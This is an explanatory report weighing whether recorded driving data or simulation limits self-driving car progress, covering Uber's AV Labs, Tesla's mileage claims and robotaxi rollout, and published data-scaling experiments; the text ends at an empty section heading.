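# Real driving data or simulation: which one limits the development of autonomous vehicles

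## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

An autonomous vehicle is a car or truck that drives itself using software, cameras, and often radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses). In parts of some cities, passengers can already hail one with nobody behind the wheel. Developers disagree about what stops these cars from working in many more places. Some think they need more recordings of real driving, because the situations the software handles badly are rare and cars have to drive a very long way to encounter them. Others think that good simulation can supply those situations, and that recording another million miles of ordinary traffic adds little.

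JBizNews' *Uber Eyes Turning Millions Of Drivers Into Sensor Network For Self-Driving Firms* reports that Praveen Neppalli Naga, technology chief of the ride-hailing company Uber, described a plan to collect data for self-driving companies from the cars of Uber's own drivers. "The bottleneck is data," Naga said at an event in San Francisco on 30 April 2026, adding that the underlying technology was no longer holding anyone back. The remark started a long argument on the technology forum Hacker News. Critics replied that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses simulation to generate any school-crossing scenes it lacks, while Tesla has billions of miles of data and still struggles to deploy driverless cars.

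These critics are mostly anonymous, and their two examples are weaker evidence than they suppose. Tesla relies on cameras while Waymo also uses lidar, so the companies differ in more than mileage. Another commenter in the same thread blamed the poor cameras in Tesla's older cars. Tesla's record suggests that an enormous store of recordings is not enough, but it doesn't show whether a developer with good sensors and few recordings would gain from having more. Waymo did not begin with simulation alone either. One of its defenders in the thread recalled that it had driven about 20 million real miles before it started to expand.

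### Uber AV Labs

Naga was promoting Uber's AV Labs, a team that collects driving data for the companies building self-driving software. Uber launched it in late January 2026, as Awan (2026) reported in *Uber launches AV Labs to collect long-tail autonomous vehicle data*. The long tail is the many kinds of driving situation that are each rare but together account for much of the risk. An edge case is any one of them that a driving system may handle badly. Guo (2026), an Uber vice president, made the case for the team in *Accelerating the world's autonomous future*, calling edge cases "a major bottleneck" and arguing that progress no longer depends on simulated environments alone.

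The collection cars carry the cameras, lidar and radar of a robotaxi, but people drive them on normal paid Uber trips. Hawkins (2026), in *Uber is deploying its own self-driving cars again, just not as robotaxis*, reports that the fleet began with a single Hyundai Ioniq 5. Uber planned to have 500 of them on the road worldwide in 2026, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Uber to deploy 500 Hyundai Ioniq 5 electric SUV with sensors*. Its finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, set a target of at least 2 million miles a month by the end of the year. With 500 cars, that is 4,000 miles per car each month, or a little over 130 a day, which is believable for a working taxi. Krishnamurthy also guessed that a developer needs at least 10 million miles of data before its first public driverless launch. The full fleet would collect 10 million miles in five months at the target rate.

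Krishnamurthy also pointed to the 40 million trips Uber fulfils daily and the edge cases that come up on them. But almost none of these edge cases are recorded in a form a developer could use. If the average trip covered only three miles (a deliberately low assumption), Uber's drivers would travel 120 million miles a day, compared with 2 million recorded miles a month. Naga's larger idea, putting sensors on ordinary drivers' cars, would increase the share that is recorded, though Naga conceded that Uber must first understand the sensor kits and get clarity from each state on what drivers may record and share.

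Uber offers the data to its partners free of charge. Hawkins names Wayve, WeRide, Nuro and Waabi among those partners, and S&P Global AutoTechInsight lists Avride, Waymo and WeRide as companies the 500 cars will support. The AutoTechInsight list may reflect signed agreements or only an intention. Uber's web page for the service, *Driving autonomous forward*, advertises more than 100,000 hours of footage from the United States and Europe. The page shows partners' logos but doesn't link any of them to the footage. As of late 2026, there seem to be no public reports that any developer has signed up for the data or that the data has improved how any developer's cars drive.

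Uber has a commercial interest in giving away recorded driving data. It once built its own self-driving cars, but sold that unit after one of them killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 and after years of heavy losses, and has since made deals with nearly every major robotaxi developer except Tesla (Fortune, 2026). S&P Global (2026) counts agreements with more than 25 companies across robotaxis, freight and delivery. Uber also agreed to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in both Nuro and the carmaker Lucid, whose joint robotaxi began tests without safety drivers in November 2026 (Gil, 2026, *Uber’s Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area*). It has lobbied in Washington and New Jersey for a rule that would make driverless cars share a platform with human drivers (Popa, 2026, *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app*). Uber does best if many developers succeed and all of them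 need it, and it has much more to offer them if the scarce input is recorded driving rather than a good simulator. This interest doesn't make Naga wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence from somebody else.

### A test for the bottleneck

The binding constraint is the input whose increase would speed progress most if the other inputs stayed the same. The test is to double each input in turn, holding the others fixed, and compare what improves. People use "bottleneck" more loosely, often for anything they would like more of.

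A hypothetical system makes one serious mistake every 10,000 miles. If its developer doubles the recorded driving and retrains the same model, it makes one every 11,000 miles. If the developer instead keeps the original recordings and doubles the practice in simulation, it makes one every 15,000 miles. Simulation is therefore what limits this developer for now. The same test a year later may give the opposite result, because a system with plenty of simulated practice can run short of real scenes to base that practice on.

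The test is hard to apply, partly because doubling an input can mean different things. A developer can double its mileage by driving the same commute twice as often and learn almost nothing, so it matters whether the miles or their variety doubles, and Guo's argument is about variety. Twice as many simulated hours are easy to buy, but it is unclear what doubling the realism would mean. The inputs also interact. A small model may lack the capacity to learn what new recordings contain, in which case a developer that added data and saw no gain would be wrong to conclude that data does not matter.

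Naga's complaint was also partly about money, saying that developers lack the data because "they don't have the capital to deploy the cars." On that reading, capital is the scarce input, and data is one of the things a developer would buy with it. This seems implausible for Waymo, which has Alphabet behind it, but much more plausible for Uber's smaller partners, and there may be no single answer for both.

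Factors other than recordings and simulation could also limit development. One is the size of the model, which is the number of adjustable values in the neural network. A larger network can capture more kinds of situation, but it has to produce an answer on the car's own computer within a fraction of a second. Another is computation for training, since processor time costs money whether the examples come from a road or a simulator. Sensors may be the limit when a camera faces a low sun, because training can't restore a pedestrian who never appeared in the image. A fourth factor is evaluation, which is how developers find out whether a new version drives better than the old one. Without it, a developer may add data and not notice that the car drives worse.

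### Training a car and establishing that it is safe

Driving recordings and simulation are both used to train autonomous vehicles and to establish how safe they are, and much of the dispute confuses these two uses. Training changes the driving policy, the part of the system that turns what the car perceives into a path or into steering and braking. Establishing safety means measuring how often the policy fails, without changing it.

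Training a driving policy and estimating its crash rate require different data. For training, a developer wants far more emergencies than real roads supply, but data weighted this way can't give a crash rate by itself. Suppose a simulator stages 1,000 scenes in which a child runs out between parked cars, and the policy avoids the child in 990. The ten failures are useful for training. To estimate a collision rate, the developer must also know how often children run out like this on the streets where the car will work. If it happens once every 100,000 miles, a 1% failure rate means one collision every 10 million miles. If it happens ten times as often, it means one every million miles. Only observation of real streets can supply that frequency. The 1% failure rate also applies to real streets only to the extent that the simulated child and street resemble real ones.

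One participant in the Hacker News thread suggested that Uber's recordings might be more useful for evaluation than for training, because a developer could compare its software's choices with what human drivers did in the same spot. Another asked how anyone could know that a car had handled a simulated emergency correctly without real outcomes to check against. Guo claims that AV Labs serves both training and evaluation. The question of whether data is the bottleneck needs a separate answer for each, because data could limit showing that a car drives safely even if it doesn't limit teaching the car to drive.

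### How a driving policy learns

In imitation learning, a developer trains the policy to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. A recording might show a driver slowing behind a cyclist, then passing with a wide gap. The policy receives the same scene and proposes a path, and training adjusts the policy's network so that its next proposal is closer to the driver's path. Imitation learning is the most direct use for recordings like Uber's.

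Its best-known weakness is covariate shift, in which an imitating policy's own small errors carry it into states that its training data did not contain. A policy that steers slightly too far right, for example, might end up half a metre closer to the kerb than the human drivers ever were. It has no examples from that position, so its next decision is likely to be worse, and the one after that worse again.

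Mistakes can compound over a drive. Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second, and each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance (ε) of being a mistake that puts the car in an unfamiliar situation. Over a minute of driving, or T = 600 decisions, the expected number of such mistakes is εT = 0.06. If the policy recovers from each one immediately, it makes no other bad decisions. If it never recovers, a mistake at decision *t* also spoils the remaining T − *t* decisions, and the expected number of bad decisions rises to about εT²/2, or 18. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the total in the first case and quadruples it in the second. Real policies fall between the two.

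More recordings of driving make the car's mistakes rarer. They help less in teaching it to recover from those mistakes, because careful drivers seldom drift towards the kerb and so seldom show how to get back. A simulator can deliberately start the car near the kerb so that it can practise recovering.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to earn a high score. On a simulated motorway ramp, the policy might earn points for progress, lose a few for hard braking and lose many for a collision. It attempts the merge thousands of times, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Since the early attempts include crashes, developers do this almost entirely in simulation. The policy needs realistic traffic to train in, but no human example of the manoeuvre. If the simulated drivers always give way, the policy scores well by forcing its way in, and it does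 the same on a real ramp.

Developers also have to choose how to test the trained policy. Open-loop evaluation compares the model's proposed path with a recording that does not change in response. If the model proposes to swerve left where the recorded driver went straight on, the test measures the distance between the two paths, but the next image still comes from the straight one. Small errors therefore cannot build up, which hides covariate shift. A model can also score badly for waiting behind a stopped van that the recorded driver went round, although both choices may be fine.

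Closed-loop evaluation lets the model drive, so its actions change what happens next. If it drifts half a metre towards the kerb, its next view is from half a metre nearer the kerb, and it has to cope with that. Testing a model this way on real roads puts everyone on them at some risk, and doing it off the road requires a simulator.

One Hacker News commenter argued that the real product in Uber's offer is "shadow mode", in which a developer runs its software against real Uber trips without putting its own car on the road. This is an open-loop test if the software only makes proposals while the Uber driver drives. It can cheaply flag many moments when the software and the driver disagree. But the developer has to recreate those moments in a simulator to find out what would have happened if the car had followed the software's proposal.

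### What counts as simulation

The simplest kind of simulation replays a recording and lets the policy control one car in it, while all other traffic moves as it did in the recording. This works as long as the policy drives much like the recorded driver. If the policy brakes two seconds earlier, the car behind keeps its recorded speed and drives into or through the policy's car, so the result can't be used to judge either driver.

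Reactive simulation gives the other road users their own policies, so the car behind can brake too. Many such simulators leave out images and treat cars and people as boxes moving over a map. That makes them fast enough for the very large number of attempts that reinforcement learning needs. But the policy being trained receives the cyclist's exact position, whereas on the road it would first have to detect the cyclist, sometimes in rain.

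To test the whole system, a developer has to simulate the sensor readings. The developer can reconstruct a recorded street as a three-dimensional scene and produce the camera and lidar readings from a slightly different position. This tends to work near the original route and less well further away. Another option is a world model, a neural network that generates how a scene would develop after given actions, often including the sensor readings. Waymo's generated scenes come from a world model.

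Each method leaves some sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a system performs in simulation and how it performs on the road. Each also uses data from real driving, whether to recreate the streets, to model how traffic behaves or to train the world model. One participant in the forum argument asked whether Waymo hadn't needed its real miles before it could build a generative model. That is a fair point, and it makes the choice between data and simulation less clear-cut than either camp's slogans suggest.

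### Supervised and driverless miles

Companies quote supervised and driverless miles as if they were the same sort of evidence. The system drives supervised miles while a human watches and must take over when needed. Most of these miles come from driver assistance in private cars, which engineers class as Level 2 on a scale of automation from 0 to 5. Driverless miles have no human responsible for the driving and belong to Level 4, in which the car drives itself within a defined area and set of conditions.

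Robotaxis can collect driving data with or without a human monitor on board. Motional, Hyundai's self-driving company, began testing with Uber in Las Vegas in 2022 in cars with human monitors who could take control at any moment, according to TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026). Tesla's service in Austin began in June 2025 with monitors in the passenger seat and added some fully driverless rides in January 2026, according to a Fortune article (2026) on the developer Waabi.

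Supervised miles can be excellent training data. When a driver grabs the wheel, the recording marks a moment when something may have gone wrong and shows what the human did about it. Supervised miles are much weaker evidence of safety, because both the human and the software contribute to a mile without a crash, and nobody knows for certain what the software would have done if the human had done nothing. In Uber's collection cars, people do all the driving. The recordings can serve as training examples and supply scenes for a simulator, but they contain no driving by the software whose safety is in question.

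### One rare situation, counted

Suppose a ladder slides off the roof of a van on a fast road once in every million miles driven. A fleet that drives 30 million miles a day would encounter this about 30 times a day. One that drives 4 million miles a week would encounter it about 4 times a week, and Uber's collection cars, at their target of 2 million miles a month, about twice a month. All three fleets would soon have examples. If the event were a hundred times rarer, the largest fleet would still encounter it every three or four days, but the second would wait about 25 weeks and Uber's cars more than four years.

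The long tail consists of many such situations. In a simplified example with 10,000 kinds, each occurring on average once in 100 million miles, a fleet meets one of them about every 10,000 miles, often enough that its cars need to handle them. If encounters are independent, the chance that the fleet has never met a given kind after M miles is e^(−M/100 million). After Krishnamurthy's 10 million miles, that chance is about 90%, so the fleet has had about 1,000 of these encounters but has still not seen roughly 9,000 of the 10,000 kinds. After a billion miles it has probably seen them all. Real roads also produce situations that occur only once in 10 billion miles, and after a billion miles the fleet would still not have seen about 90% of those kinds. An encounter also helps only if the car keeps the recording and a person or program finds it among the hours of uneventful driving.

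A simulator can drop the ladder any number of times, at any speed and in any weather, without hurting anyone. But someone or something has to specify the ladder first, and a developer that has never seen or imagined one won't know to include it. A Hacker News commenter guessed that companies discover rare cases on the road and then work out how to simulate them. The simulated drivers also have to react realistically. On a real motorway, the car in the next lane may swerve away from the ladder into the space that the policy was about to use. If the simulated car holds its lane in every run, the policy will learn that the space is free.

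## Tesla's ten-billion-mile threshold

Tesla probably has access to more driving data than any other company, so its record is a good test of the claim that data is the bottleneck. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system (FSD) is a Level 2 system that steers, brakes and follows a route while the owner watches. FSD had 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of September 2026, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a report on Tesla's quarterly results. In January, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said that a car needs roughly 10 billion miles of data before it can drive without anyone watching it. Tesla's customers passed that total in May. They still have to watch the road, although Tesla now runs a taxi service of about a thousand cars, most or all with no human monitor on board.

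### From a customer's car to a training set

Tesla made the case for learning from customers' cars at an investor event in April 2019. Andrej Karpathy, then its senior director of AI, argued that a sophisticated enough neural network would handle unusual road situations if it was trained on a large and varied set of them. Tesla already had hundreds of thousands of cars that could collect examples. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes the loop that Karpathy called the "data engine". Engineers find a situation that the software handles badly, fetch similar examples from customers' cars, retrain the network on them and send the new version to the fleet.

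Collecting the right examples is difficult. A Tesla films the road with eight cameras and logs its speed, steering, pedals and position, but uploading all of this from millions of cars would be impractical, and most of it would be useless. The car therefore saves a short clip only when a trigger, a small program that tests for one condition, fires. In a talk at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2021, Karpathy described 221 triggers that Tesla had written for one project, judging the distance and speed of other vehicles without radar. One trigger fired when the radar and the cameras disagreed, another when a car seemed to be speeding up with its brake lights on, and another when there were objects on roofs, such as canoes.

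Engineers can also request examples of a specific situation. In 2019, Karpathy described a bicycle on a rack at the back of a car, which the network had detected as two separate objects. Tesla requested similar images from the fleet, had people label each car and its bicycle as one object, and retrained the network.

Requests like this only help with problems that somebody has already noticed. To find problems nobody has noticed, Tesla runs new software in shadow mode on customers' cars. If the software predicts that a van will stay in the next lane and the van pulls across two seconds later, the car has recorded both the mistake and the right answer. Tesla can also check driving decisions by comparing the software's proposed path with the human driver's, though this has the usual weaknesses of open-loop evaluation.

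A clip is useful for training once it is labelled with the answer the network should have given. For imitation learning, the human driver's actions are the label. For a network that locates other road users, Tesla produces many of the labels automatically. A large network in a data centre processes the whole clip, taking as long as it needs and using later frames to interpret earlier ones. If a pedestrian disappears behind a parked lorry and comes out two seconds later, the large network can estimate where the pedestrian was in between. The smaller network in the car can then learn from these labels to keep track of people who are briefly out of view. Ashok Elluswamy, who now leads Tesla's AI work, said at its AI Day in August 2021 that the company had labelled 10,000 clips this way within a week, a job that would have taken people months.

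A larger fleet gets through this loop faster. Suppose engineers want 1,000 clips of ladders falling off vans, again assuming one every million miles. Tesla's fleet, at 29 million miles a day, could supply them in five weeks. Uber's collection cars would take about 40 years. If the triggers caught only a tenth of these events, Tesla would need most of a year and Uber about 400 years. This is the best argument for recorded driving, and it holds even if routine miles are uninformative, because a fleet has to drive them to reach the rare events.

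### Six billion miles, then ten

Musk's earlier figure comes from *Master Plan, Part Deux*, published in July 2016. He expected worldwide regulatory approval to require "something on the order of 6 billion miles", and wrote that Tesla's fleet was then learning from just over 3 million miles a day. At that rate, the fleet would have taken five and a half years to reach 6 billion miles.

In January 2026 Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving needs "roughly 10 billion miles of training data", because reality has "a super long tail of complexity". Electrek's *Elon Musk moves goalpost again* (2026) treats this as an increase from an earlier requirement of 6 billion. That is a little unfair, because the 6 billion figure, from 2016, was about convincing regulators that the cars were safe, not about teaching the cars to drive. Electrek's better complaint is that Musk had promised unsupervised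 driving by the end of 2025, when the fleet had logged only about 7 billion miles. That promise is odd if he believed 10 billion were needed.

CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training* reports that Musk gave the figure in reply to a post about the chip company Nvidia, whose self-driving plans had just attracted attention at a trade show. Tesla's supporters were arguing that Nvidia lacked real-world miles, and a requirement of 10 billion would put it years behind. Musk doesn't seem to have explained how he arrived at the number, so it is best read as a rough guess that also suited his company.

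Tesla's count reached 10.03 billion miles in early May, including more than 3.7 billion in cities, according to CarScoops' *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack ‘Safe Unsupervised’ FSD*. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) reports that the fleet doubled its pace from 14 million miles a day at the start of the year to about 29 million by late April. If it only kept that pace, the total would have passed 16 billion by early December.

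Customers drove these miles with FSD engaged, but Musk spoke of "training data", which can be a much smaller amount. Karpathy said that the 2021 project's training set contained a million clips of about ten seconds each and took up 1.5 petabytes. That is about 2,800 hours of video, or 100,000 miles at an average of 36 mph. Ten billion miles of training data would be 100,000 times as much, or 150 exabytes at the same quality. Tesla surely trains on far more now than it did in 2021, since it has moved to networks that learn the whole task of driving, but it is hard to believe that it trains on anything like this amount. Musk probably used "training data" loosely, to mean the distance a fleet has to drive before it has encountered enough rare events.

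Even on that reading, the count is a poor measure. It leaves out miles driven with FSD off, when the cars can still record a human driver for the policy to imitate. When FSD is on, the software is driving, so a policy that imitated an uneventful mile would mostly learn to do what it already does. The useful moments come when the owner takes over or the software nearly makes a mistake. CleanTechnica's writer, who has used FSD for six and a half years, asks whether the 10 billion miles include the constant failures of the 2024 version. Tesla's running total does include old versions, and those miles may have been more instructive because owners had to correct the software more often. As FSD improves, Tesla needs more miles to collect the same number of corrections.

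### What Tesla runs without a supervisor

Tesla began removing the human monitors from its Austin taxis in January 2026, when the company was still about 3 billion miles short of Musk's threshold. Many cars kept their monitors for months, which helps explain why reports from that spring disagree about whether the service was driverless. By August the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026).

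On 2 November, Fort Worth became the seventh city where Tesla runs robotaxis without an attendant in the car, joining Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). All seven are in Texas or Florida, which restrict autonomous vehicles less than most states do. The fleet includes ordinary Model Y cars and the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. The Cybercab began paid rides in Austin in September and in Dallas in November, with Miami, Las Vegas and Arizona next, according to Pappas's *Musk Says Passengers Do 'Unspeakable Things' In Tesla Cybercabs* (2026).

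In its *ODI Resume* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, estimated the fleet at 1,000 cars in October. Robotaxi Tracker, a website that relies on public and crowd-sourced data, had counted more than 1,300 by early December, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

Tesla's robotaxis had driven few driverless miles until recently. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports 380,000 miles in late July and more than a million by 3 September. By the end of that month the total was nearly 2 million. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but, as Kothari notes, it didn't say whether these include miles with a monitor on board. If they don't, the fleet drove 8 million miles in about nine weeks, or nearly 100 miles a day for each of 1,300 cars, which is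 possible for a taxi. Even so, Tesla's customers drive almost three times as far with FSD in a single day as its robotaxis have driven in total.

Tesla's staff can also drive the cars remotely. Musk told shareholders on 3 December that when a Cybercab gets stuck, staff connect to it and drive it like a radio-controlled car, according to 凤凰网科技's *马斯克坦言无人驾驶出租车难题* (2026). *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) found five crash reports in which a remote employee was driving, three of them since January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Motorhead found no descriptions of remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. People therefore still handle some situations that Tesla's software can't, although remote rescue doesn't disqualify a car from Level 4, which requires it to reach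 a safe stop without human help. It is less clear whether anyone watches each car continuously or only responds when one gets stuck.

Motorhead, a persistent critic of Tesla, counts 24 driverless crashes from May to September in NHTSA's records, or about one every 80,000 miles. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the cars became safer over that period. The nine crashes through July came in about 400,000 miles, or one every 45,000 or so, and the fifteen in August and September came in about 1.6 million miles, or one every 105,000. Motorhead takes the fifteen later crashes as a sign that the cars are becoming less safe, but mileage was growing faster than crashes.

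Many of these crashes were probably minor. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports eight Cybercab crashes in the two months after the Austin launch. Four happened in driverless service, at about 5 mph or less, and the two with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver. Musk said at the shareholder meeting that he knew of "zero injuries", according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). That seems to conflict with a report Tesla had filed with NHTSA. According to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, a robotaxi in Dallas hit a pothole at about 29 mph in September, and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care.

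Private owners still have to supervise FSD. In spring, Musk's target for unsupervised FSD in their cars was the last quarter of 2026 at the earliest. By October, Tesla was promising it for 2027, according to Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026).

Ten billion miles doesn't seem to mark a real boundary. Tesla's first driverless rides came before the fleet reached that total, and customers' cars still need supervision well after it. Supporters of the data argument can point out, however, that Tesla's driverless service grew quickly in the months after the fleet passed the threshold.

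### Possible reasons for the gap

Tesla's cars rely on cameras, without lidar or radar. Miller thinks this is harder to overcome than a shortage of data, because glare, darkness and fog can completely hide a hazard from the cameras. In 2016 and 2019, Teslas using Autopilot, an earlier driver-assistance system, drove into the sides of white lorries that their cameras had failed to distinguish from a bright sky. NHTSA later investigated four FSD crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2023.

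Tesla replies that people drive with their eyes and that road signs and signals are designed for eyes. Karpathy called lidar "a crutch" that gives a false sense of progress, and Musk has since argued that extra sensors make a car less safe when they disagree with the cameras. Tesla's driverless service shows that cameras are enough for some streets in some conditions, but not yet how the cars cope with dense fog, though a car can also slow down or stop in fog.

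Tesla's case is especially hard to interpret because its huge fleet depends partly on its choice of cameras, which may also have limited what its data contains. Miller estimates that a Waymo car in 2019 may have carried more than $100,000 of sensors and computers, while Tesla's approach added perhaps $2,000 to a car, so Tesla could put its equipment in every car it sold.

The computers in older cars are another limit. Musk told the shareholder meeting that a hardware bug had left Tesla's HW3 computer with one-eighth of the memory bandwidth of its successor, AI4, instead of the planned one-third or so, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*. About 4 million cars have HW3. The computer has to read the network's adjustable values from memory repeatedly as new images arrive. If that reading is what slows it down, a car with an eighth of the bandwidth can run a network only about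 an eighth as large at the same speed. More data can't do much about that. Tesla has promised free upgrades to customers who bought FSD, though Lambert reports that it skipped a question about HW3 upgrades on its October earnings call. Owners of newer cars still have to supervise the system too.

A driving system may learn very little from routine miles. Well over half of the first 10 billion miles were outside cities, and extra data usually helps less as a collection grows. Tesla says its triggers discard routine driving and keep the exceptions. That is a good answer for rare events, but some failures are common. In October NHTSA opened a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, though it had yet to decide whether to investigate. If the allegation is true, a shortage of recordings is an unlikely cause, because Tesla's customers drive past schools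 every weekday. Some of them presumably speed there, and a policy trained to imitate them could learn to do the same.

Supervised driving also gives Tesla little experience of what happens when nobody can take over. If FSD hesitates at a blocked lane, the owner takes the wheel, so the software never has to find its own way out. Waymo makes a related argument when it calls the path from driver assistance to full self-driving a "false summit", as Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*. Tesla's recent problems fit this explanation well. Its driverless cars get stuck, and some have crashed at walking pace or while a remote employee was moving them. In December Musk admitted that Tesla had not finished the software that owners will need to rescue a stuck Cybercab, according to Landymore (2026) in *Elon Musk Is Rushing a Tesla Business Move*. Ten billion supervised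 miles were unlikely to reveal how much that software would matter, because every car had a driver who could take over. Tesla is now gaining this experience quickly. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles, while Tesla's robotaxis reached 10 million about a year and a half after the service began.

When a shareholder asked why the taxis don't cover a wider area, Musk replied that Tesla has to expand carefully and confirm that the cars can handle especially dangerous junctions and complicated rail crossings. Tesla has good reason to be careful, since a company that removes the supervisor can no longer leave responsibility for the driving with the owner. But outsiders would find it hard to test Musk's explanation, because a very careful company with an excellent system might expand no faster than a less careful company with a mediocre one.

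Musk's answer suggests that evaluation is part of the problem. If Tesla has to check individual junctions and crossings, it can't reliably tell from its billions of miles where the cars will fail. Its published safety figures don't settle this either. Tesla reports one major collision every 5.3 million miles with FSD engaged, against one every 660,000 miles for the average American driver. But the FSD miles had a human ready to intervene and were mostly outside cities, where crashes are less common. Electrek adds that Tesla and NHTSA count crashes differently.

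### Why Tesla simulates as well

Tesla has used simulation for years despite its large fleet. At the 2021 AI Day, Elluswamy said that some scenes, such as people running along a motorway with their dog, are hard to find even with so many cars. Others, such as a crowd of hundreds crossing a road, are easy to find but hard to label. Simulation was also useful for closed-loop testing. By then, Tesla had used 371 million simulated images in training.

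In October 2025 Elluswamy described a newer tool, a neural simulator. It is a world model trained on Tesla's own recordings, and it generates the images that all eight cameras would record. The driving policy responds to each set of images with an action, and the simulator generates the next set based on that action, so the test is closed-loop.

Elluswamy's main reason for building the simulator was to evaluate FSD, since a good open-loop score doesn't guarantee good driving. Tesla can take a scene in which an old version of FSD made a mistake and let a new version drive through it. Engineers can also alter the scene, for example by making another car cut in, to create an emergency that the original driver never faced. Elluswamy added that Tesla could use the simulator for large-scale reinforcement learning.

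Tesla, the company with the most road data, has decided that recordings alone aren't enough, at least for evaluation. But it trained its simulator on those same recordings to reproduce how streets look and how traffic moves, so a company without a large fleet might find it harder to build one as good. It is also difficult for outsiders to judge how realistic Tesla's simulator is.

### What the case cannot separate

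During 2026 Tesla's total supervised mileage probably more than doubled, and its driverless service grew from a few cars in Austin to seven cities. It is hard to tell how much the extra data contributed to this progress, because over the same period Tesla also updated its software, introduced the Cybercab and gained its first real driverless experience. Any of these could account for some of the progress, and the growth in the number of taxis was partly a business decision. Comparing Tesla with Waymo doesn't isolate the effect of data either, because the two companies also differ in sensors, maps and the use of remote drivers.

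Tesla could find out how much the data matters by training two copies of the same network with the same amount of computation, one on all of its clips and one on a random half. It could then compare how they drive in the simulator and in supervised cars. If the copy trained on half the clips drove almost as well, another 10 billion miles of the same kind would be unlikely to help much. Tesla doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

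## Experiments that vary the amount of training data

NVIDIA and Waymo have published experiments close to the one that Tesla has not published. Their researchers trained similar networks on different amounts of recorded driving and measured how much the extra recordings helped. They then fitted a scaling law, a curve that relates a model's error to the amount of data, the size of the model or the computation used in training. A developer can use such a curve to estimate how much another 10,000 hours of driving would reduce the error before paying to record them.

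### What more hours gain

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on ten sets of NVIDIA's own recordings from more than ten countries. The sets ranged from 16 to 8,192 hours, and each was twice the size of the one before and included all of it. The researchers tested the network only in places that the training recordings did not cover, so it couldn't do well by memorising streets.

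The network received one image from the front camera, the car's speed and acceleration, and an instruction, such as to turn in 40 metres. It then proposed the car's path for the next three seconds. The main measure of error was the distance between the end of that path and the point the human driver reached. This was an open-loop test because the proposals had no effect on the car.

The last doubling of the training data, from 4,096 to 8,192 hours, cut the average error by 2.6%, from 93.6 cm to 91.2 cm. The amount of data was almost the only thing that changed. The network was the same, and so was the amount of computation, because training made four passes through the smaller set and two through the larger one.

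Over the whole range, the results fit this curve:

error = floor + βx^c

Here x is the number of hours, the floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data, β sets the size of the part that data can remove, and c sets how quickly that part shrinks as x grows. Naumann and colleagues scaled the errors so that the largest was 1, and found a floor of 0.543, β = 1.358 and c = −0.396. At 8,192 hours, βx^c is about 0.038 and the total error is about 0.581. Unlimited data would remove only that 0.038, reducing the error by about 6.6%, or 6 cm out of 91.

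Each further gain also takes more data. Each doubling of the data removes about 24% of the error that remains above the floor. Starting from 8,192 hours, Naumann and colleagues estimated that a 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, a 3% improvement about 29,000 and a 5% improvement about 273,000.

A large fleet could record even 273,000 hours. NVIDIA's cars averaged about 31 mph, and at that speed Uber's 500 collection cars would record 273,000 hours in a little over four months if they met their mileage target. With FSD engaged, Tesla's customers drive that much in about seven hours. But according to this curve, that much driving would move the end of the proposed path less than 5 cm closer to the human's.

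The forecasts may underestimate how much data is needed. When the researchers fitted the curve only to the sets of up to 2,048 hours, it predicted that reducing the error to 91.2 cm would take 4,793 hours of data, but it took 8,192. The prediction for turns was further off, at 2,789 hours for a result that also took 8,192.

A more basic problem with drawing conclusions about data from the curve is that average distance from a human's path is a poor measure of driving. *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), a post by KE:SAI, a research group that publishes open driving models, uses an example to show that a car which stays in its lane at a different speed can score worse than one that swerves off the road. At 70 mph, driving 5% slower than the human did puts the car almost 5 metres behind after three seconds, which counts as a larger error than drifting 2 metres sideways off the carriageway.

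Rare events also have little effect on the average. Suppose a hazard appears in one test example out of 100,000, and new recordings reduce the network's error on that example from 10 metres to zero. The average error falls by a tenth of a millimetre. Guo's case for Uber's recordings depends on this kind of improvement, so NVIDIA's curve could flatten completely without contradicting it. But the curve does undermine the idea that adding more of the usual mixture of driving keeps making a car much better at ordinary driving.

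An earlier study, *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), found larger gains. It used recordings from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, in training sets ranging from 10,000 clips to 4 million (about 30,000 hours). Open-loop error was proportional to x^−0.188, where x is the amount of training data, so each doubling of the data cut the error by about 12%. The study did not estimate a minimum error that more data could not reduce, and having only a handful of data points would make it hard to tell whether one exists. The largest set also needed about 50 times as many training steps as the smallest, so the gain took much more computation as well as more data.

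### Data or model size

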